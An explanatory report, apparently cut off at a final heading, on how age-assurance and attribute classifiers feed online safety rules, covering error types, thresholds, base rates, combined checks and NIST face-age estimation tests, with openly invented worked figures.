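# Safety rules that depend on uncertain age and attribute classifiers, and how their errors spread

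## Rules that depend on a guess about the user

Many online safety rules apply only to certain people, most often children. A website may have to keep minors away from pornography, and a chatbot company may want to give teenagers a tamer product than it gives adults. Either way, the company usually doesn't know which of its users are minors, so it turns to an attribute classifier, software that infers a personal characteristic, such as age or sex, from a face, a name, a piece of text or a pattern of behaviour. Such software is often wrong, and the rule is then applied to the wrong people, so that a child gets material meant for adults or an adult loses access to something legal.

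ChatGPT can restrict an account even when its owner has done nothing to prompt it. OpenAI predicts whether the owner is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, the times of day when the account is active and how long it has existed. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move an account from the adult version to "ChatGPT for Teens" even if the owner gave a date of birth at sign-up. The owner gets an email, and the chatbot reduces gore, sexual or violent roleplay and some other material. An adult who wants the adult version back has to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults have already been placed in the teen version by mistake.

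### From evidence to rule

A system like this has four parts, and each can fail while the other three work. The evidence is the information the software uses, such as a photograph, a passport or months of account activity. The classifier turns that evidence into a score, such as an estimated age of 19.4 or a 70% probability that the user is under 18. The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. The rule determines what happens as a result.

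One company often determines a user's age range while another controls access. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, call the first the evaluator and the second the enforcer. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), also separates an "age assurance result" from an "age-related eligibility decision". The enforcer typically receives only a yes or a no, so it can't tell a user who cleared the threshold easily from one who barely cleared it.

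In the simplest failure, the evidence belongs to the wrong person. The gaming company Roblox told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that users share accounts and swap devices with siblings and adults. It said it watches for play patterns that don't fit the recorded age and may then ask for another check. Evidence can also be too poor in quality to use. McIlroy-Young (2025), in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, expects people with bad cameras and bad lighting to have problems more often, which would most affect people who can't afford better equipment. Software can also misread documents. A birth date written 05/09/2010 is in September in some countries and in May in others, and software that picks the wrong reading will get the person's age wrong for four months of every year.

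Circumvention is any deliberate attempt by a user to obtain a wrong classification or avoid the check. Examples include wearing a false moustache, feeding the computer a synthetic video in place of the camera's picture, and getting help from an older friend. Circumvention needs separate treatment from ordinary error because a classifier's score on a test of honest users does not measure how well it handles users who try to fool it.

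The score can be wrong even when the evidence is good. NIST, the US standards institute, ran age estimation software on frames from a phone video of a 58-year-old staff member. The estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame, and they also tended to be above or below the true age. Taking another photograph may correct a random error, though it may also let in a 17-year-old who keeps trying. It does little for a 25-year-old who looks 17, because the software will make the same systematic error again.

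People choose the threshold, and no choice removes both kinds of mistake. Raising it lets fewer minors pass but turns away more adults, and lowering it does the reverse. A service can therefore buy the best classifier available and still treat a large share of young adults as children because it has set a high threshold.

A rule can be applied wrongly even when the user's age is correct. A website has to determine which country's law governs a visitor, often from the visitor's internet address, which a virtual private network (a service that routes traffic through a computer elsewhere) can disguise. Labels that were correct also become outdated as children grow up.

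The rule also determines how much a mistake affects the user. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish "safer defaults", such as switching off personalised feeds or night-time notifications, from blocking. If the software takes an adult for 17, that person loses a few features under safer defaults but loses access to the whole site under blocking. Services with safer defaults also tend to have long relationships with their users, so they have time to notice and correct a mistake. A pornography site may not have that time, because a person may visit only once and have no account or history there.

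### Verification, estimation and inference

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. It covers three approaches, which rely on different evidence.

Age verification uses an identity document or an official record. Software or a person reads the date of birth from a passport or driving licence and calculates the user's age. The harder part is checking the document, which under the ISO/IEC standard must be genuine, current, not revoked, and belong to the person presenting it. The user doesn't always have to show the document again. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) also counts it as age verification when a bank, insurer or government agency that already knows the customer vouches for their age.

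Age estimation relies on a physical characteristic, usually the face, though developers have also used voices and hand shape. A machine-learning model analyzes a selfie or short video and returns an age or a range of likely ages, without needing the user's name.

Age inference draws on other information. A credit card or marriage certificate, for example, suggests that a person has reached the minimum age for getting one. Increasingly the information is activity on the service itself, as in OpenAI's "age prediction". Sources differ on whether to call this inference or estimation. ISO/IEC classify the analysis of behaviour, such as social media data, as estimation. New York's rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, a law restricting personalised feeds and night-time notifications for minors, allow platform activity as evidence for inference, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids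 Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Ofcom also uses "inference" when a platform judges age from activity. From here on, account history and activity count as evidence for inference, whatever a given source calls them.

Verification is the most accurate of these approaches for people who have identity documents, but services often guess instead, partly because many people don't have them. About 9% of US adults lack a valid driving licence, according to *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post by Eric Rescorla on the blog Educated Guesswork. Minors are even less likely to have documents. In Germany, as Lueks and colleagues note, the law requires an identity document only from people over 16, so a service that must separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds would be asking for a document that many honest users can't produce.

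The other reason is that many users are reluctant to prove their age. In a UK poll that Lueks and colleagues cite, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app. This matters to companies because they lose users who give up at the check. Estimation takes a few seconds in front of a camera, while inference requires nothing from the user because it runs on data that the company already holds.

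Users don't necessarily share the companies' preference. Lueks and colleagues also report a 2024 Australian study in which about 38% of adults were comfortable giving a face scan or voice print to prove their age, while two-thirds were comfortable showing an official ID card. The more convenient methods are also less accurate. Rescorla and colleagues find that facial estimation cannot reliably tell whether someone is just above or just below an age limit, which is where accuracy matters most. Inference from behaviour doesn't work when a user first arrives, because there is no behaviour to analyse yet. Ofcom left it off its list of methods capable of being "highly effective", and adds in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children.

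### False acceptance and false rejection

An age check can mistake a minor for an adult, which is a false acceptance, or an adult for a minor, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is measured among minors and the false rejection rate among adults, and neither can be calculated from the other. If 100 minors take a check and four pass as adults, the false acceptance rate is 4%, regardless of how many adults took it.

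Much of the literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but different sources use these terms in opposite senses. As Rescorla explains in the blog post, "positive" means only that a test detected its target, and the target of an age check could be adults or minors. In the ISO/IEC standard, a positive is a person over the threshold, so a false positive is a child who gets in. Meta's 2026 settlement with a group of US states uses the terms the same way, judging by PBS's *Amid legal battles social media companies are trying harder*. New York's rules do too. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* mentions acceptable false positive rates for 16- and 17-year-olds, which makes sense only if a positive is a pass.

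McIlroy-Young defines a false positive the other way round, as a user whom the model wrongly places below the threshold. Within four pages, the same paper also lists successful spoofing of the camera as a false positive, although a minor who spoofs the camera gets in. A buyer therefore learns very little from "a 2% false positive rate" in a vendor's brochure without knowing which error it measures. To avoid this confusion, the text below uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection", even where a source used other terms.

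The term "false rejection" can be misleading. The social media service Yubo runs separate communities for under-18s and for adults. If its software took an adult for 16, that would be a false rejection in the sense used here, but the adult would be placed in a space for children, not turned away. The harm depends on the rule, because the terms describe only the direction of the mistake.

### Other terms

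The base rate is the share of the checked population that has the attribute. If 50 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, the base rate of minors is 5%. When an attribute is rare, even a decent test can be misleading. Rescorla gives the example of a COVID test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 100 people had taken it in 2010, before the disease existed, about five would have tested positive, all wrongly. Similarly, if a service has hardly any minors among its users, most of the accounts its software flags as belonging to minors may belong to adults.

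Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference in years between estimated and true age, whether the estimates are too high or too low. Software that estimates a 17-year-old as 20 and a 30-year-old as 29 has errors of three years and one year, so its MAE is two. Developers often quote MAE, and it does track progress. On the same collection of visa photographs, NIST's figure fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in the evaluation it published in 2024. But MAE is a poor guide to what a rule will do, because it doesn't show whether errors put people on the wrong side of the age limit. At a limit of 18, the three-year error in the example lets a child in, while the one-year error changes nothing.

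A challenge age is a threshold set above the legal age, and anyone whose estimated age falls below it gets a further check. If the legal age is 18 and the challenge age is 25, someone the software estimates to be 22 has to show a document. Educated Guesswork puts the usual gap between the two ages at two to five years. The higher threshold keeps false acceptances down by deliberately sending many young adults to a second check, and those who can't pass it become false rejections.

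A classifier abstains when its confidence is too low to give an answer, for instance because a selfie is too dark. New York's rules call this an inconclusive result. McIlroy-Young suspects that developers will often just reject these users, in which case the system never records that the result was inconclusive.

The fallback is what the system does when the classifier abstains, fails or faces a dispute. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), an account gets the more protective version of ChatGPT when OpenAI has too little information to judge the user's age. In New York, a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*. One service can therefore treat someone as a child while another,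 with the same lack of evidence, treats them as an adult.

### Why most of the evidence concerns age

Legislation is the main reason for rules that depend on a user's age. Australia has barred under-16s from social media accounts since December 2025, the UK expects its restrictions for under-16s to take effect in spring 2027, and New York's rules start in January 2027. Age checks have increased accordingly. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on a sample of 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

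Age is also easier to study than most personal characteristics because most people's birth dates are in official records. A tester who has a photograph, the date it was taken and the subject's birth date can measure exactly how far off an age estimate is. NIST has assembled about 11.5 million photographs from US government collections for this purpose.

Other attributes also trigger rules. A women-only service may admit a new member only if software classifies her face as female. Sex, age, race and ethnicity are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts discrimination based on them. Race and ethnicity seldom decide what a user may see, but they matter when someone checks whether a classifier is fair. Under the ISO/IEC standard, error rates should be similar across gender, ethnicity and other groups, and an auditor can measure this only if each person's group is known. If nobody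 recorded it, the auditor may have to guess it with a second classifier, which makes its own errors.

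## How classifier error becomes error in the rule

The same mean absolute error (MAE) can produce very different numbers of wrong decisions, depending on the threshold and on who uses the service. Any figure below without a named source is invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### From years of error to wrong decisions

Suppose the errors of some software that estimates age from faces follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of its estimates then fall within 3 years of the true age. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is about 2.4 years, because the MAE for such a distribution is about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

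A site with an age limit of 18 runs this software on a girl aged 17 and a half. She gets in if the software overestimates her age by at least half a year, which happens 43% of the time. If the site uses a challenge age of 25 instead, the same software, with the same MAE, has to overestimate her age by at least seven and a half years, which happens 0.6% of the time.

The improvement inconveniences adults. At a challenge age of 25, the site stops 88% of people aged 21.5 and 3% of people aged 30.5, and asks them for more evidence.

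| True age | Chance of clearing a threshold of 18 | Threshold of 21 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 20% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 17.5 | 43% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 18.5 | 57% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 21.5 | 88% | 57% | 12% |
| 30.5 | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

Anyone choosing a threshold needs a table like this with real results. NIST (2026) publishes the equivalent in its report cards on individual algorithms. For various values of x and y, they give the proportions of people aged x whom the software estimates to be younger than y and at least y.

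Better software helps only a little near the age limit. If the standard deviation halves to 1.5 years, the girl still clears a threshold of 18 in 37% of attempts. As Rescorla and colleagues point out, people don't look noticeably different on their birthday from how they looked the day before, so someone just under the limit will always have close to an even chance of passing. Better software helps more further from the limit. A challenge age of about 21 now keeps the girl out as reliably as 25 did before, so far fewer adults in their early twenties have to find a document.

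MAE also ignores the direction of an error. A program that underestimates everyone's age by 2.4 years has the same MAE as one that overestimates everyone's age by 2.4 years. At a threshold of 18, the first program lets in no minors, while the second lets in everyone aged 15.6 or older.

Rare large errors matter too. Suppose one photograph in twenty is badly lit, and errors on those photographs have a standard deviation of 8 years, against 2.7 for the rest. The MAE is still about 2.4, but the girl's chance of passing at a challenge age of 25 nearly doubles, to 1.1%. For this reason, the bell curve probably understates how often real software wrongly passes people. In May 2026 the lowest false acceptance rate in NIST's challenge-25 test was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

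*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's main report on age estimation, calls MAE "not an appropriate metric" for age verification because it doesn't count large overestimates. In its tests on photographs from US immigration offices, an algorithm from Neurotechnology had a lower MAE among young adults than one from Yoti (3.7 years against 4.1). Yet at a challenge age of 25, Neurotechnology's algorithm passed 35% of 17-year-olds, while Yoti's passed 11%.

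The same software can also perform very differently at different age limits, which a single MAE doesn't show. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, tested a model for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and found an overall MAE of 2.94 years. With no safety margin, the model estimated that 2% of adults were under 18. It estimated that 21% of people aged 60 or over were under 60, the age at which some pensions start. Its errors were larger among older people.

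### Averages over ages

The false acceptance rate among minors is an average, so it depends on the ages of the minors tested. A 17-year-old passes for 25 more often than a 14-year-old, who rarely does. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore warn that a test set with an unrepresentative mix of ages gives an unrepresentative rate.

As a remedy, they propose weighting the error rate at each age by both the share of the population who are that age and the likelihood that someone of that age would try to get in. They call the weighted average "ineffectiveness". They estimate the likelihood of trying with a rough model in which 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only about 1% of 13-year-olds, and they say a local analyst should replace this model with a better one.

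The weights make a large difference to the false acceptance rate. For the bell-curve software with a threshold of 21 and equal numbers of minors at each age from 13 to 17, the rate is 4.9% if every age is weighted equally. It is nearly 10% if the ages are weighted by that model of who would try, because most of the attempts in the model come from 17-year-olds.

The same thing happens among adults. At a challenge age of 25, the software stops about 13% of adults on a service whose users are spread evenly from 18 to 71, but 58% on a service for people aged 18 to 29. A company running a student dating app would therefore greatly underestimate its false rejections if it relied on the 13% figure from a test report.

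Hanaoka and colleagues count it as an error when a 21-year-old is stopped under a challenge age of 25. They reject the argument that a 21-year-old should expect the check, reasoning that a challenge age exists only because the technology is imperfect. That seems the right way to count errors, but some stops matter more than others. Having to show a driving licence is a small nuisance for someone who has one, while someone who doesn't can't get past the check.

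### Groups with different errors

So far, the software's errors have had the same distribution for everyone. Now suppose that this distribution applies only to group A. For group B, the software overestimates age by 1.5 years on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 4 years instead of 3. The groups could be men and women, or people born in different regions.

At a challenge age of 25, a 17-and-a-half-year-old passes 0.6% of the time in group A and 6.7% of the time in group B, about eleven times as often. The difference in MAE is much smaller, 2.4 years in group A and 3.4 in group B. Few estimates exceed the true age by the 7.5 years needed to pass, so a modest increase in error can multiply the number that do. Group B's bias alone would raise false acceptance to 2.3%, and its extra noise alone would raise it to 3.0%, but together they raise it by more than the sum of those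 two increases.

An overall figure can hide this difference between groups. If group B makes up a fifth of the minors, the combined false acceptance rate is 1.8%, which looks acceptable but doesn't match the rate for either group.

Young adults in group B benefit from the same bias, since the site stops 69% of those aged 21 and a half, compared with 88% in group A. Using the same threshold for everybody therefore protects children less in group B and inconveniences young adults more in group A.

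To bring false acceptance in group B down to 0.6%, the site would need a challenge age of 29 for that group, and it would have to know which group each visitor belongs to. It would then stop 23% of 30-and-a-half-year-olds in group B, compared with 3% in group A. Using 29 for everyone would raise group A's figure to 31%. Fixing one disparity tends to create another, and the same conflict arises when checking fairness between sexes and ethnic groups.

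### Weighing one mistake against the other

To set the threshold, someone still has to decide how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection.

The standard approach, from decision theory, is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, given the probability that each class is the true one (Elkan 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). For an age rule, let p be the probability that a user is a minor, Cr the cost of a false rejection and Ca the cost of a false acceptance. Correct decisions have zero cost.

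If the service restricts the user, it makes a mistake only if the user is an adult, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cr. If it leaves the user alone, it makes a mistake only if the user is a minor, and the expected cost is p × Ca. Restricting is cheaper when

p × Ca > (1 − p) × Cr

which rearranges to

p > Cr / (Cr + Ca).

If letting a minor through is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, the service should restrict anyone whose probability of being a minor is above 1/11, or 9.1%. That includes even a user who is 90% likely to be an adult, since the remaining 10% is above the threshold. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying the weight of every outcome by the same positive number changes no decision, according to lecture slides on the method from LMU, a university in Munich.

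People disagree about the ratio. A parents' group might put it at 1:100, which gives a threshold of 1%, while a civil liberties group might put it at 1:2, which gives 33%. The two groups would then make opposite decisions about a user with a 15% chance of being a minor, even though they agree on the evidence. A better classifier doesn't settle the disagreement, but it leaves fewer users between 1% and 33%, where the groups' decisions differ.

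The ratio also differs from feature to feature. In the table, the costs are in arbitrary units and entirely made up.

| Feature | Cost if an adult loses it | Cost if a minor keeps it | Restrict if the chance of a minor exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time notifications | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Graphic roleplay | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Public posting | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| All three as a package | 15 | 52 | 22% |

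If a user has a 25% chance of being a minor, a service that decides feature by feature would switch off notifications and graphic roleplay but leave public posting on. A service that can only move the whole account to a teen version would switch off all three, even though the user is below its threshold for restricting posting. If the user has a 10% chance of being a minor, the second service would leave graphic roleplay on, even though the threshold for that feature is 5%. A single "teen" label for each account is simpler to build and explain, but it gets some features wrong even when the probability is exactly right.

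An appeal that lets an adult undo a mistake in a minute also lowers Cr, so the service can justify restricting more people. If the ratio falls from 1:10 to 1:50, the threshold falls from 9.1% to 2%. But a company might set its threshold on the assumption that adults will appeal, then make the appeal so unpleasant that many don't.

The formula also requires a real probability. Among users given a 9% chance of being a minor, about nine in a hundred should be minors, and many classifiers' scores don't meet this condition. According to another set of LMU slides, the theoretical threshold isn't always best in practice, for instance because the model is of the wrong kind or the data are limited. The slides recommend trying several thresholds on data set aside for this and measuring the cost of each. In an example about granting credit, the formula gave a threshold of 75%, but the threshold with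 the lowest measured cost was substantially different.

### Base rates

The probability that a user is a minor also depends on the base rate of minors on the service. Suppose 10% of a service's 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors. The service infers age from account activity, with a false acceptance rate of 12% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

- Of the 100,000 minors, 12,000 pass as adults and the software flags 88,000.
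- Of the 900,000 adults, the software flags 45,000.
- It flags 133,000 accounts in total, and 34% of them belong to adults.

The 34% is so much higher than the 5% false rejection rate because adults greatly outnumber minors on this service.

If only 1% of the accounts belonged to minors, the same software would flag 58,300 accounts, and 85% of them would belong to adults. If half the accounts belonged to minors, only 5% of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. A company may therefore find that flags are nearly always right when it tests its classifier on equal numbers of adults and minors, but it learns very little about how often they will be right on a service with few minors.

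The best challenge age also depends on the base rate of minors. Suppose a toy population contains only people aged 17 and a half and people aged 21 and a half, the original face software estimates their ages, and passing a minor counts as ten times as bad as stopping an adult. If the two ages are equally common, the best threshold is an estimated age of about 24.7. If there are nine adults for every minor, it falls to about 19.7, because a higher threshold would stop many more adults for each extra minor it caught.

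To justify a threshold of 24.7 in the population with few minors, one would have to treat a false acceptance as 90 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of ten times. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that, in general, the frequency of each class and the seriousness of misclassifying it matter only through a single ratio, so making minors rarer has the same effect as making mistakes about them less serious. A challenge age of 25 therefore implies assumptions about both how serious each error is and how common minors are, whether or not the people who chose it considered them.

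### Adding a second check

Services usually let flagged users contest the flag. Suppose the service with a million accounts offers everyone it flags a face check with a false acceptance rate of 3%, and all 88,000 flagged minors try it once. The check wrongly passes 2,640 of them. Together with the 12,000 minors the software never flagged, 14,640 are treated as adults, a total false acceptance rate of 14.6%.

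The combined false acceptance rate is a + (1 − a) × b, where a is the false acceptance rate of the first check and b that of the second. This is higher than the rate for either check alone because the second check gives users flagged by the first another way to pass.

If each flagged minor tries the face check three times, and one failure doesn't change the chance of passing the next attempt (the results are independent), the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. About 7,700 of the flagged minors would get through, raising total false acceptance to 19.7%.

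The face check exists to help adults who are flagged. If 70% of the 45,000 flagged adults appeal by taking it and 90% of those succeed, 28,350 regain access and 16,650 stay restricted. Of those still restricted, 13,500 never appealed, so a more accurate face check would not help them, though a quicker or less intrusive one might.

With three independent tries, nearly all adults who appeal would eventually pass, and the number of adults still restricted would fall to about 13,500. The retries would free about 3,100 more adults but also let in about 5,000 more minors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the two errors are weighted, and it clearly isn't if admitting a minor counts as ten times as bad as restricting an adult.

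The service could also require everyone to pass both checks. If the errors are independent and the face check rejects 10% of adults, false acceptance drops to 12% × 3%, or 0.36%, and false rejection rises to 14.5%. Under the original arrangement, if every flagged user took the face check once, false acceptance would be 14.6% and false rejection 0.5%, even though each check has the same error rates in both arrangements when tested separately.

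Winecoff and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Rules*, a guide for regulators, conclude that when a system routes users between methods, testing each method isn't enough to establish the system's accuracy. They want companies to meet accuracy limits for each method and for the whole system, with both false acceptances and false rejections counted in real use. Multiplication was enough to work out the simple examples above, but it isn't enough for most real systems.

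### Errors that repeat

Multiplying the rates assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster on the same people. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself almost daily since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimation software on 1,991 of the pictures. The six algorithms they describe rarely underestimated his age. Their estimates were typically around five years too high, and this gap often persisted throughout the period from 2001 to 2023. The estimates also changed from one day to the next by roughly one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm.

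The effect of retries depends on whether the face check repeats the same errors for the same people. If its 3% false acceptance rate comes entirely from minors whom the software always classifies as old enough, three tries let in no more people than one, and total false acceptance stays at 14.6%. If every minor has an independent 3% chance on each try, three tries raise the total to 19.7%. In an intermediate case, a tenth of minors pass 30% of the time and the rest never do. The face check's false acceptance rate is still 3% for one try, but it rises to 6.6% for three, which brings the total to 17.8%. A test that takes one photograph of each person cannot distinguish these cases.

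The difference is starker for an individual. Suppose the software persistently overestimates the age of a boy of 17 and a half by five years, with day-to-day errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. At a challenge age of 25, he has about a 5% chance of passing on each try and about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A classmate of the same age without the persistent overestimate has practically no chance, even after many tries.

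Rescorla and colleagues treat repeatability, meaning that the same person gets the same answer each time, as a security property in its own right. A service can make up for poor repeatability by limiting attempts, but then it has to keep records of who has failed. Those people are more likely than others to be children, so limiting attempts creates the kind of data that privacy rules are supposed to prevent.

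Errors can also repeat across methods, because users who are hard for one method to classify are often hard for another. An 18-year-old student may look much like a 17-year-old and behave much like one online. In the worked example, the face check cleared 90% of the adults who appealed, but that might be its success rate among adults of all ages. If the flagged adults are mostly 18 to 20 and the check clears only 60% of those who appeal, 26,100 adults stay restricted instead of 16,650.

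Among minors, the effect depends on whether they must pass both checks or only one. Suppose half the minors are 16 or 17, with false acceptance rates of 20% for the activity check and 5% for the face check, and the younger half have rates of 4% and 1%. The averages are still 12% and 3%. If minors must pass both checks, the false acceptance rate is 0.52%, instead of the 0.36% that multiplying the averages gives. If passing either is enough, the rate is 14.5%, slightly below the 14.6% that independent errors would give, because the minors most likely to pass the face check are also more likely to have already passed the activity check.

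### Scoring the same account again and again

Services that infer age from activity typically do so more than once, so a single error rate is ambiguous. Suppose a service rescores every account monthly, wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors each time, and keeps each flag in place until the user appeals. If the errors are independent, 46% of adults will have been wrongly flagged within a year. If the software misclassifies the same adults every month, the figure stays at 5%. The true figure would be somewhere in between, depending on how much people's behaviour varies and how similar the software's successive results are. An adult who has successfully appealed could also be flagged again the next month, unless the service exempts people who have proved their age.

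Repeated scoring has the opposite effect on minors, since the software may miss a minor in March but flag them in April. But new accounts have no activity to score yet, so they have to start with a default. According to Rescorla and colleagues, YouTube initially gives its unrestricted version to everyone who claims to be 18 or over, then moves users to the teen version if their activity suggests they are minors.

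Until the software has enough activity to estimate a user's age, the false acceptance rate among minors who lied about their age is 100%. If the software needs 30 days of activity and has a 12% error rate after that, and accounts last 300 days on average, these minors spend about 21% of their time with adult access. A minor who opens a new account every month would always have adult access.

### Users who choose their own route

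Test results for an age-check method usually describe people who were told to use it. On a real service, users often have a choice of methods, and they don't choose at random. Suppose a site offers three methods with false acceptance rates of 1%, 2% and 8%. If minors spread themselves evenly across the methods, the overall rate is 3.7%. If they learn which method is weakest and all use it, the rate is 8%. If they can try each method in turn and the errors are independent, 10.7% of them will be accepted by at least one.

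For this reason, a limit on each method's error rate doesn't hold for the whole system. New York's proposed rules would have allowed each method to pass up to 15% of 17-year-olds (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025, *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). A 17-year-old who could try three methods that just met the limit, again with independent errors, would get through 39% of the time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes the same criticism of New York's final rules, which set standards for individual methods even though methods that each pass their test can still perform poorly in combination.

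Winecoff and Cooper nonetheless want services to offer several methods and let users choose, because no single method works for everyone. They accept that this gives minors more opportunities to get round the rule, but they think the tradeoff is worthwhile because the aim should be to reduce harm rather than to keep out every minor. Their argument is stronger for night-time notifications than for pornography, because minors have more reason to look for the weakest method when a service blocks them outright.

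### Thresholds from one population used on another

A threshold that worked well in a test can fail on a different set of users. If a developer sets a challenge age of 25 by testing only people from group A, it will expect 0.6% of 17-and-a-half-year-olds to pass, but 3.7% will pass on a service where half of the users that age belong to group B.

Even within one population, choosing a threshold and measuring its performance on the same pictures makes the results look better than they are. Athar and colleagues tested a version of their system that sent cases close to an age limit to a document check. They chose the smallest margin around the limit that kept false acceptance to 1% on the test images, then reported false rejection on those same images. They acknowledge that the result is not independently validated, and they also give results without a margin for comparison. Their test set was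 deliberately balanced by age, unlike the population that actually enrolls, so the overall error rates would change in use even if the software performed identically at every age.

### What counts as a failure

The word "success" is a final source of confusion. Rescorla and Cooper distinguish returning any answer from returning the correct one. A face check that produces an estimate for 99% of users might be advertised as 99% successful, even if it misclassifies half of 18-year-olds as minors. New York's proposed "total accuracy minimum" had a similar gap. It limited false acceptances and inconclusive results among minors but not false rejections, so software that classified everyone as a minor would have met those limits.

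They propose a "collective maximum failure rate" instead, which limits the share of users who can't prove their age by any available method. Testing each method separately gives only a rough estimate of this share. Rescorla and Cooper cite an Australian test in which Yoti's face software rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, and a US survey in which 15% of people aged 18 and 19 had no valid photo identification. If the two problems were unrelated, about 8% of 18-year-olds would fail both ways. If the software rejected everyone without identification, 15% would fail both ways, and if it rejected none of them, no one would.

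Only measuring the whole system can narrow that range. This is harder than testing one method because it requires finding out the true ages of people who gave up halfway or never appealed.

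## Tests of age estimation from faces

The largest public tests of age assurance cover only software that estimates age from a photograph of a face, but they are very detailed. The software's error rates in these tests depend heavily on the developer, the person photographed and the type of camera.

### From a photograph to an age

SwinAge, the model that Athar and colleagues built for Aadhaar, works in a fairly typical way. It first finds the face and marks the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until those five points match a standard template of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network originally trained to recognise faces reduces the aligned picture to a set of features, and a smaller network turns those features into an estimated age. Without the alignment, the mean absolute error rose from 2.94 years to 3.77.

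Producing a single number like this is called regression. Developers train the network on photographs labelled with ages, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce the difference between estimate and label. Early in SwinAge's training, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so large errors count heavily. The penalty gradually changes to one that levels off for large errors, because a very large error may mean that the label is wrong.

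Other models treat each age as a separate class. The network assigns a probability to every age, and the software reports the expected value, which is the average of the ages weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the network assigns 30% to age 16, 30% to 17, 20% to 18 and 20% to 24. The expected value is 18.3, so the user clears a threshold of 18, even though the model gives a 60% chance that they are a minor. A service that receives only the 18.3 lacks the probability it needs to weigh the risk of admitting a minor against the risk of rejecting an adult.

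NIST invited developers to submit a function trained specifically to decide whether a person is over 25, and Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that this worked better than estimating an age first. Five of the first six developers compared their usual age estimate with the threshold. The sixth, Unissey, passed people whose estimate was above 25, instead of 25 or above. Because its software gives ages in whole years, this raised the effective challenge age to 26. The share of girls aged 14 to 17 who passed fell from 12.7% to 7.4%, which a buyer could easily mistake for the result of better software.

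Age estimates are more accurate on average for teenagers than for older people. SwinAge's mean absolute error was 0.75 years for children up to 5, 2.07 for people aged 15 to 20 and about 3.76 for those aged 55 to 65. Small children's faces change quickly, so even a few months make a visible difference. Teenagers of the same age can be at different stages of physical development, and the legal limits of 16 and 18 fall within this age group.

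Errors also tend to go in the wrong direction for child safety. Athar and colleagues' models overestimated young people's ages and underestimated older people's on every collection of photographs they tried. The average overestimate for people under 20 was 0.3 years on Aadhaar photographs and 5.8 years on a collection of celebrity photographs. They attributed the larger overestimate partly to styling.

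### NIST's photographs and measures

Developers' own accuracy figures are hard to compare. Athar and colleagues warn that differences in how researchers set up a test can change the mean absolute error (MAE) by more than the gaps between competing models. NIST avoids this problem by running every developer's software on the same photographs. Developers submit compiled programs, which NIST runs on its own computers without examining how they work. Entry is free, and each developer can submit a new version every four months.

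The photographs come from four US government collections.

| Collection | Images | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.25 million | 5.74 million | Mostly live captures, ages 0 to 99 |
| Border crossings | 2.72 million | 0.63 million | Webcam, often at an angle or underexposed, ages 14 to 91 |
| Police mugshots | 1.48 million | 1.48 million | Standard equipment, ages 17 to 99, only the year of birth known |
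| Immigration office applications | 1.05 million | 0.80 million | Plain background, proper lighting, no glasses, ages 14 to 98 |

In report cards such as NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), FPR(x, y) is the share of x-year-olds whom the software estimates to be y or older, and FNR(x, y) is the share it estimates to be younger than y.

NIST's "Challenge 25" ranking uses FPR(17, 25), the share of 17-year-olds who pass at a challenge age of 25. The published figure is an average of 12 rates, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth, according to the developer ROC's account of its own results (2024). The 12 groups count equally, so the average doesn't predict the error rate in any particular country.

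Another scenario, "Child Online Safety", concerns people aged 13 to 16 who might want to use a chat room reserved for teenagers. Such a service has to keep out both younger children and adults, so NIST also reports errors for ages 8 to 12 and 17 to 22. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that Yoti led this category in October 2024, with an MAE of 1.88 years and a true positive rate of 57%. If a true positive is a teenager whose estimated age falls inside the four-year band, Yoti's algorithm placed 43% of them outside it, which is roughly what one would expect with an average error of almost two years.

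### Results since 2014

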